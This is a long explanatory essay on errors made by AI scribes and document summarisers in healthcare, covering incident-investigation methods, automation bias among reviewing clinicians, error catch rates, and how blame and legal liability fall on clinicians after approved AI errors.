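Conventional hospital software gives some idea of how hard it is for a healthcare provider to go further. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England without assigning blame, examined the electronic systems that hospitals use to prescribe and administer medicines. Its *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that managing these systems' risks falls largely to individual hospital trusts, many of which lack the resources, skills or support to do it well. Lessons often travel through informal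 networks, so they may never reach the people who design or buy the software. HSSIB also found no core national patient safety standards for designing or procuring these systems, and no national enforcement of the safety standards that manufacturers must already meet by law. General practices are unlikely to find this work easier than hospital trusts do.

A practice can still pass its questions to someone with more power. The MHRA told Pulse Today that manufacturers should try to reduce hallucinations and the harm they cause. But when it searched its Yellow Card database, it found no adverse incident reports related to AI scribes. Healthwatch England found mistakes in scribes' notes, so the main reason for the lack of reports is probably that errors go unreported.

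HSSIB began an investigation of AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026. As background, HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal emerging risks. The investigation will look at how people understand accountability for the technology locally and nationally, and a report is due in summer 2027.

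Until such routes work better, a local team can at least state honestly why it stopped. If it stopped only because it could not investigate further, "Unknown; we have asked the supplier" is a more useful last line than "distraction".

### Would better practice rescue the method?

Running several chains helps. In the London case, each chain led to a remedy that the others had missed. Card considers using two chains for the medication error, one asking why nobody checked the wristband and the other why staff failed to identify the patient verbally. He calls this unusually thorough but notes that it would still follow only 2 of the 30 pathways. In the two-cause tree, three chains that overlapped as little as possible would cover 14 of the 62 causes, or 23%.

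A few well-chosen chains may find the causes that matter most, even if they miss others. It makes sense to start one at each safeguard that failed, as the London chains do, rather than ask about the summariser three times in slightly different ways. But the team still has to choose the starting points, notice where the chains meet and decide which causes to act on. The five whys method doesn't help with any of this, and Minoura's warning about long lists of causes also applies.

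Another response is that the reviewer is the weak point and needs better training. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the AI-scribe company Heidi, argues this in *Logging the hazard* (Healthcare Today, 2026), a sponsored article in which he declares his commercial interest. He says that the safeguard for a technology already in daily use is a clinician who reads the output carefully, and that almost nobody has been trained to do this. If he is right, an investigation that ends with "train the reviewer" may still have found a systemic cause, since a lack of training would affect anyone doing the job.

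Training may well be scarce, but it does not make reviewers immune to flawed AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and the other suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, adds that the participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to remove the problem, but it cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done, because every participant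 had taken the course.

Changing what the reviewer sees can add to what training achieves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all trained in AI. Everyone could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from three other kinds of model. This group scored significantly higher. The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear which helped, and it used written cases, which don't reproduce the conditions of a busy clinic. But a team whose chain of whys stopped at "more training" would not have considered changing the display.

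Adding a second reviewer has a similar limit. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of a radiotherapy clinic where a second physicist checks each treatment plan. If the clinic is too busy, time pressure can make both physicists miss the same item. They can even miss it for different reasons, one because of the rush and the other because of a confusing screen. Two summarisers working through the same overfull inbox could fail together in the same way.

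### If the questions may branch

A team that answers each "why?" with every cause it can support, and follows all of them, no longer assumes a single causal path. If it also keeps all its findings, it no longer assumes a single root cause. Serrat's version drops the single path but still assumes a single root, because the team picks one cause at the end.

A team that uses a branching tree can still believe that the most distant cause is the best target. It could draw the whole two-cause tree and act only on the 32 causes at the tips, ignoring the 30 in between. In the medication example, if someone had asked why the forcing function was missing, its absence would no longer be at a tip, so the team would ignore it. Card recommends that the team identify all the key hazards, wherever they are in the tree, and either address each one or deliberately accept it.

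The stop rule also still applies. Each branch ends where the team's knowledge or power ends, though two branches that both end at "ask Anima" make the gap harder to overlook. A tree also can't easily show circular causes. Wong and Pawlicki describe a case in which front-line staff make a mistake partly because managers have written a flawed procedure, and the managers have not corrected it partly because staff have not reported similar mistakes. Asking "why?" about either problem leads back to the other.

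It is debatable whether the branching version is still the five whys. It keeps the habit of asking why about each answer, the part Ohno's followers value most. But it produces a causal tree, which Card lists among the techniques that should replace the five whys. "Causal tree" seems the better name, because a hospital that says it has "done a five whys" usually means that it has a single chain.

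## Why human reviewers approve wrong AI output

A causal tree for an approved AI error always has a branch for the reviewer, but "the reviewer missed it" rarely explains what went wrong. To keep a wrong output out of the record, a reviewer has to notice the incorrect text, judge that it is wrong, correct it, and save or send the corrected version. Any of these four steps can fail, and each failure needs a different remedy. The table uses a false diabetes diagnosis as an example.

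| Step | How it might fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The reviewer skims the summary without comparing it with the letter. | More time per letter, or a display that marks diagnoses the letter does not contain |
| Judge | The diagnosis looks odd, but the reviewer assumes the hospital found something new. | A quick way to ask a clinician or the hospital |
| Correct | The reviewer deletes the diagnosis from the summary but leaves its code in the record. | Software that links the code to the text |
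| Save or send | The reviewer corrects the summary but saves the original. | Software that keeps the correction by default |

By Noble's account, the London summariser completed the first two steps and at least began to correct the summary, but the failure occurred when saving it. The summariser had already stopped trusting the summary, so automation bias doesn't explain the false entry.

Noble's account is second-hand, so an investigator would want to see the half-corrected version, if the software kept it. If that version never existed, the summariser may not have noticed anything wrong, and the inquiry would have to restart from the first step.

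A reviewer can also notice a problem and still let it through. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag is less work, but it could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means reassuring the patient and documenting a reason not to do a biopsy, and if the AI is right, the patient comes to harm and the doctor may be liable. A summariser who doubts a diagnosis in a letter is in a similar position, since deleting a real diagnosis could also hurt the patient.

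### Trusting the output too much

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In an early demonstration with medical images, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the exact figures do not carry over to any deployed tool.

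More recent trials use advice from real language models. In the 2025 trial of 44 AI-trained physicians, researchers planted errors in only three of the six ChatGPT recommendations given to one group, and that group scored lower than the group given error-free advice.

Two features of the design make the size of the effect hard to interpret. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes only these two groups and no control group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help the second group got from good advice rather than harm from the bad advice. But consultation was voluntary, and the roughly 30% of physicians who never opened the advice could not be misled by it, so comparing the whole groups probably understates the effect on those who did.

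### When the evidence contradicts the AI

In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers trust an AI less once they have seen it fail. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with a fictitious disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

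The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each category recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each category from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

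In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. They missed both that the labels were wrong and that the drug didn't work.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits an existing belief, may have contributed. The physicians in the second experiment treated about 23 of the 30 highly sensitive patients on average, so they saw many recoveries after treatment and had only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. They treated about 11 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients. Physicians who treated more of this group tended to rate the drug as more effective for it, although the extra doses had no effect.

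In the first experiment, neither a positive attitude to AI nor a belief that this system was reliable had a detectable effect on how the physicians gave out the drug. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer who is sceptical of AI checked its output carefully.

Sensible deference is a more charitable explanation than bias, but it explains the physicians' prescribing better than their ratings. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and may well have assumed that somebody had validated the system. Doctors are trained to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the researchers accept that their experiments cannot fully separate bias from deference. However, a physician can reasonably follow a protocol and still report, when asked, that both groups recovered equally often.

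### What written cases can show

Experiments like these can show that the AI's advice caused the mistakes, because the researchers know the right answer, control what the AI recommends and can keep everything else the same. In a real clinic it is often unclear who was right, and a doctor who agrees with a wrong output may have reached the same conclusion independently.

These studies cannot show how often such mistakes happen at work, or even whether the problem is better or worse there. Clinicians at work usually know more about a patient than a short description contains, which should help them spot errors, but they also have less time and more interruptions. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* learned each patient's outcome at once, whereas a summariser who files a false diagnosis may never hear about it. The participants were also self-declared doctors on a survey platform, though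 the researchers asked them twice whether they were doctors.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. The study moved closer to practice by giving physicians AI suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient. But such trials concern diagnosis and treatment, which are different tasks from checking a summary against a letter. A trial that scores a physician's reasoning also would not detect someone who reasoned correctly and then saved the wrong file.

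### Fluent notes and repetitive checking

Attention declines during long, monotonous checking. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Reviewing AI output is somewhat similar, because if most summaries are correct, the reviewer rarely finds anything to change. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, cites Ohde and colleagues' argument that people have underestimated how mentally demanding this work is, because humans tend to take the path of least effort.

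The errors may also be harder to spot than before. A garbled sentence from an old dictation program looks wrong, but a language model can put the wrong drug in a well-written sentence. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". The idea is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent wording worsens automation bias.

Patients' reports to Healthwatch England are consistent with fluent errors being easy to miss. Its July 2026 report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, draws partly on 44 stories from a short survey open to anyone. Several patients had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it, but the patient found it traumatic to receive a false diagnosis and then be told it was a typo.

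Press coverage at the end of August brought out further cases, which Stanciuc describes:

- A test result read "null demyelination". The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was left believing they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
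- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

These errors call for different checks. The clinician would have had to look at the test result again to find the missing "null", and remember what the summary should contain to notice the missing migraine instruction. The Prozac sentence should have been easier to catch, because anyone who had led the consultation could have recognised it as false from memory. That it was missed suggests nobody read the note closely, although the published accounts do not describe what checks took place. The Prozac entry seems to be a hallucinated fact, although Stanciuc writes that no one in these cases was misled by one.

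The stories cannot show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes, and one patient thought a recent clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The stories also omit errors that patients never notice. The unnamed NHS employee in the London case told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know there was a problem.

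Doctors who use AI scribes seem to vary widely in how they review the notes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs, included 141 who used the technology. Some 44% of these users said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of it, 16% corrected a tenth or less. Those who corrected little may have had better notes or checked them less carefully. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant, but they could judge only the errors they had found.

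### How many errors get through

The reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they stop, strongly affects how many errors get filed. Suppose an organisation processes 1,000 AI summaries a week and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong summaries corrects 16 and files 4. If the catch rate drops to 50%, the reviewer files 10 wrong summaries a week, or about 520 a year.

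Both starting figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to establish. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on what counted as a failure. The 2% figure is an assumption about serious errors in one imaginary tool, not an estimate for AI documentation in general.

A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about using AI to check clinical notes, collects published figures on how many errors people catch. In one study, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would file 13 to 15 of the 20 wrong summaries. In another study, clinicians who had the source document next to the note found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for word-level omissions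 found 61.8% on average, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%.

It is less clear whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, says they may be, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. But in the planted-error study, physicians caught both at about the same rate.

A more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that reviewers approve. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AI-written summaries a week, and an update halves the share that are wrong from 2% to 1%. If reviewers become less careful because they so rarely find an error, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, they approve 5 wrong summaries a week instead of 4. The update reduces the number only if they still catch more than 60% of the errors.

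Staffing affects the catch rate too. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, 1,000 drafts would take 75 hours, roughly a full-time week for two people. Summaries of letters may be quicker to check than consultation notes, but an organisation that gives all the drafts to one person with other duties has probably accepted a lower catch rate, even if its policy requires careful review.

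Some approved AI errors are therefore predictable from the design of the work, whoever is reviewing. If the errors occur independently, a reviewer who catches 80% of them has only about a 2% chance of getting through a week without filing one. A reviewer who caught 90% would still file at least one error in 86% of weeks. An investigator could not have predicted which faulty summary would be approved, or on which day, but finding out who approved it explains little about why the organisation keeps having such errors.

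The same reasoning applies to slips like the one in London. The 80% reviewer makes about 830 corrections a year. If one in 100 goes wrong when the reviewer saves it, the organisation will file about eight summaries a year that the reviewer had already recognised as false.

Comparing reviewers could show whether one person has a particular problem, but only with enough data. By chance alone, the 80% reviewer would file seven or more errors in about one week out of nine, so a single bad week is weak evidence of carelessness. A small audit would not show whether an incident was a one-off either. If 4 in every 1,000 filed summaries are wrong, a check of 100 would find no errors about two times out of three.

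### Is a clinician in the loop a reliable safeguard?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue against relying on this review. They say it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and depends on a "fragile assumption". Clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention would have to reliably detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint from June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that review often becomes cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

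Others question whether the human adds anything. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks. If so, some of the reviewer's corrections may make the output worse. The argument is much weaker for a tool like Annie, because a person checking a summary does not need to reason better than the AI to see that the letter is about tonsillitis.

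The main reply is that review still removes many errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the invented example, 20 wrong summaries a week would enter records without review, instead of 4. Review that stops most errors is well worth keeping, but nobody should call it a failsafe or design the rest of the system as if it were one.

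Research on human-AI teams is also mostly favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared people working with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit. But only 11 of the 140 studies concerned administration and documentation, and just 4 of those measured the quality of the output against a correct answer. Comparing people with and without AI also doesn't show how many AI errors a reviewer stops.

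AI assistance can greatly reduce some errors while introducing others. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) were right without the AI and wrong with it, mostly in borderline categories. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook such errors.

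Better design can make the reviewer's task easier. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that, in the trial of accuracy ratings and traffic-light colours, the group that saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. A warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 students played clinicians classifying tissue samples, and warning them that the AI could be wrong made them adopt less of its bias.

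The format of the AI's explanation also affects reviewers' accuracy. An explanation might help a doctor verify a suggested diagnosis, so *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, says that 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

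Designers can also choose when to show the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. A diagnostic tool could prompt doctors to enter their opinion before showing its answer. Document tools and scribes can't easily do this, because they save time by writing the first draft. They could still prompt the reviewer to confirm the main diagnosis from the letter before displaying the summary, though this would save less time.

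Reviewers also need suitable working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The London summariser seems to have known enough to spot the error and had the authority to correct it. It is unknown whether they had enough time, and the software may have made the correction too easy to lose.

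*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) discusses the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who would start by giving clinicians clear and limited reviewing duties, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant oversight, partly because rushed and poorly funded services have little capacity for it. That would be a demanding standard. In the invented example, the error rate of a tool with no reviewer would have to fall from 2% to 0.4% to match the results with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, or to 1% if the reviewer catches half.

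## How blame is assigned after an approved AI error

When a reviewer has to approve an AI tool's output, they can be blamed if a wrong output gets through. Blaming a reviewer goes further than naming them as a cause, because it implies that they behaved badly and should have acted differently. Investigators, managers, patients and jurors usually already know the outcome when they assign blame, and that knowledge distorts their judgement.

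### Why people blame individuals

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* says it is a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have spotted an abnormality. The paper quotes Leonard Berlin, who studied malpractice suits in Illinois. Berlin wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray, lay jurors can see it too, and it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained professional who missed it. A false diagnosis in an AI summary is just as obvious to an investigator who already knows it is there, but the reviewer who approved it had a morning's worth of letters and no way of knowing which summary, if any, was wrong.

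Outcome bias is slightly different: people judge a decision by its result even when they learn nothing new from it about how good the decision was. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions, including everything the doctor had known at the time, and varied how the patient fared. The students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the outcome was bad, although those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. In London, a nurse questioned the false diagnosis before anyone treated the man for it. If a doctor had prescribed diabetes drugs because of the entry, the summariser's mistake would have been the same, but people would probably have judged it much more harshly.

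People also tend to explain others' actions by their character and to underestimate the effect of their situation. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writer had been told which side to take, they thought the essay partly reflected the writer's own opinion. An investigator who makes the same error concludes that a summariser was careless, when the summariser was as careful as most people but was distracted by a ringing phone.

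"Should have" reasoning compares what somebody did with an ideal. The London summariser should have checked which version they were saving, but this only describes what would have prevented the false entry, not why saving the wrong version was easy or seemed right at the time. The ideal reviewer also has unlimited time, which no real reviewer has.

### What the approval step adds

People made all these errors of judgement long before AI, but an approval step makes them easier to make because it records a name, a time and a signature. The patient's record has no such details for the decisions, probably made months earlier, that raised the risk of the AI error. An investigator who starts from that record will not learn who designed the save screen, who set the number of letters each summariser handles, or who decided that a summariser could do the checking.

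The label on the London entry named the tool but did not show who had designed the software or chosen it for the practice. When Noble had to explain the entry, he attributed it to one member of staff.

A signature also suggests that the reviewer checked the output and agreed with it, even if they had noticed the error and saved the wrong file by mistake. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who think responsibility "unduly shifts" to human operators because people see them as controlling how the technology is used. The researchers noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

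How hospitals organise investigations can make this worse. Kumar, Kline and Boylin (2020), in *Root cause analysis in the NHS*, argue that the investigating team usually consists of the clinical lead and other managers, who have an interest in the result and may want to protect the institution's reputation. Professional regulators such as the General Medical Council then rely heavily on the local analysis, so a conclusion that blames one person can affect that person for years.

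Kumar and colleagues give two examples, both doctors whose cases became famous in Britain. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was convicted of manslaughter by a jury after a six-year-old boy died in a hospital with serious staffing and IT problems. David Sellu, a surgeon, went to prison before the courts cleared him, and his hospital allegedly suppressed the wider failings that its own analysis had found. Kumar and colleagues want people who do not manage the service to carry out these investigations. They base this on published criticism and their own experience, not on a count of biased reports. Still, the conflict of interest is easy to see in a general practice, where the partners who investigate an AI error may have bought the tool themselves.

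### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. The term compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

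*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in law. A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal responsibility for a system's error because they were the last human to act. In the paper's example, a system recommends starting insulin. The clinician can accept or replace the recommendation, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Lawton lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests, as he is head of clinical AI at an NHS trust in Bradford.

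The paper compares the clinician's position with that of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In many collisions, the software handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to act. The driver would probably still be liable in a country like the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

The main difference is that "moral crumple zone" refers to blame in general, including what colleagues and the public think, whereas "liability sink" refers to legal responsibility for the harm. Someone can be one without being the other. The London summariser took the public blame, although nobody is known to have sued. A radiologist could lose a lawsuit over a tumour that their colleagues agree anyone would have missed.

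Under English law, the clinician is often the easiest person to sue, because a negligence claim against them requires less evidence than a claim against the software company. Lawton and colleagues explain that a patient who sues the company has to identify and prove a defect in the product, which requires expensive experts when nobody can fully explain the system's output. Software sold without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. If the claim against the clinician succeeds, the employer usually pays under vicarious liability, but this still requires a finding that the clinician was at fault.

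The clinician or employer could try to recover some of the money from the software company, but they would face the same problems of proof, and the company's contract may rule out such a claim. NHS England's guidance on AI transcription says that general practices also "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from its use, according to Pulse Today. In June 2026 the government said that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on liability for AI.

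Besides the financial harm, some clinicians develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an incident, and learning from what happened can help them cope. Lawton and colleagues worry that if nobody can explain the AI's mistake, clinicians will lose this benefit and learn only to stop using the AI.

### What doctors' organisations want

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants the UK to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. A developer would have to pay for harm caused by a defect even without proof of carelessness. At present, doctors risk an accusation of negligence if they reject a correct recommendation, and they risk becoming the obvious target for a claim if they follow a wrong one.

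The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) illustrates the problem with two invented cases in which a doctor approves an AI tool's error. In one, a GP follows the tool's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a week later the patient is in hospital with a severe bleed. In the other, the tool finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured by this, misses signs that should have led to further tests, and the patient later dies of lung cancer. The society suggests that the developer should share responsibility with the doctor in each case, but not that either doctor should escape it.

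Its model is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must adopt by December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and bans contracts that exclude the maker's liability. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective if it probably was and the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The society expects these rules to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, but in June it had seen no sign that the government would introduce anything similar for the rest of the UK.

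The American Medical Association (AMA) published its position on liability for clinical AI in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another.

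In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants organisations such as hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how their products perform (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

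Both organisations represent doctors, who would benefit if others paid more, but their argument about incentives is good. A developer who has to pay for defects has a reason to fix them, whereas a doctor who pays can do little except check more carefully or stop using the tool. Under the present arrangement, the approval step meant to protect patients can protect the developer instead. In an Alabama lawsuit, a patient had died after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities, and the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

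The AMA's condition that physicians use the tool "as intended" might leave reviewers unprotected when they approve an error. If the instructions require a careful check of every output, a vendor could argue that anyone who approved a wrong one did not use the tool as intended. It is also unclear how much either proposal would help a reviewer who is not a clinician, and the London summariser may not have been one.

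### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Real verdicts are scarce. In Berlin's Illinois data, the first lawsuit over ultrasound was filed more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The delay was eight years for CT scans and four for MRI. Researchers have therefore turned to mock jurors, members of the public who read about an invented lawsuit and decide it.

The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. It had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with permanent brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient. The researchers varied what the AI had found. The table combines the brain bleed results from Bettelheim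 and from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the AI did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| It found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed. | 72.9% |
| The radiologist used no AI. | 56.3% |
| It missed the bleed too. | 50% |

In the experiment's lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer did so if they also learned how often the AI was wrong, perhaps because they realised that radiologists have to dismiss some false alarms.

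Only the last row of the table resembles an approved AI error, and it has the lowest share of verdicts against the radiologist. It is about six points below the row without AI, a gap that could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that people punish a doctor more for agreeing with an AI that was wrong. The large effect, nearly 17 points, occurs when the radiologist rejects a correct AI finding.

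Axios reported on 23 November 2026 that doctors who disagree with AI could face greater legal risk. Its figures come from this same experiment, so the article is not additional evidence for the effect. It also mentions a newer study by the team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026. In that study's case, the AI correctly flags a brain bleed, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug and suffers permanent brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while others read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it.

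Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 people took part and that 53% ruled against the radiologist who had read the scan twice, a smaller share than for the single reading. The radiologist was equally wrong and the patient suffered the same harm in both scenarios, so participants were judging how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked. The most important case for approved AI errors is when the AI misses the abnormality, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame then.

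*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on treatment rather than diagnosis. In it, 2,000 American adults judged a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce liability.

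*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the test and extended it to German physicians and laypeople. In its scenario, a chemotherapy dose harms a patient with ovarian cancer after her physician consults the hospital's usual AI system. As the title indicates, following the AI's advice can again reduce a physician's liability.

These results suggest that the person who approves an AI error will not always take the blame. Assigning blame this way also gives reviewers an incentive to agree with the AI. A radiologist who thinks an AI's alarm is false risks a lawsuit by saying so, and can avoid the risk by ordering another scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. If reviewers learn that agreeing is safer, they will also overrule fewer wrong outputs, which makes their review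 less useful.

The Brown experiments asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, so participants could not divide responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company. Half of them ruled against the radiologist even when the AI had made the same mistake. Participants also read a short description alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. It is hard to know how well the results apply to letters and notes. Hindsight bias could be stronger there, because a missed bleed takes some skill to see, but any juror can read a letter about tonsillitis and notice that the summary mentions angina.

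### When people blame the hospital

People often blame more than one party when they can. Two vignette studies from June 2026 found that people held a hospital more responsible for a missed diagnosis when AI was involved. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian study of AI in facial surgery, summarises evidence that people also blame institutions more after other adverse events involving AI. But it reports that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

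People can blame the hospital more without blaming the doctor less. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, another Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents said the clinician would be responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% said the developer and 28.3% the institution. These figures add up to about 155%, so many respondents must have named more than one. The question was about responsibility in general, not legal liability.

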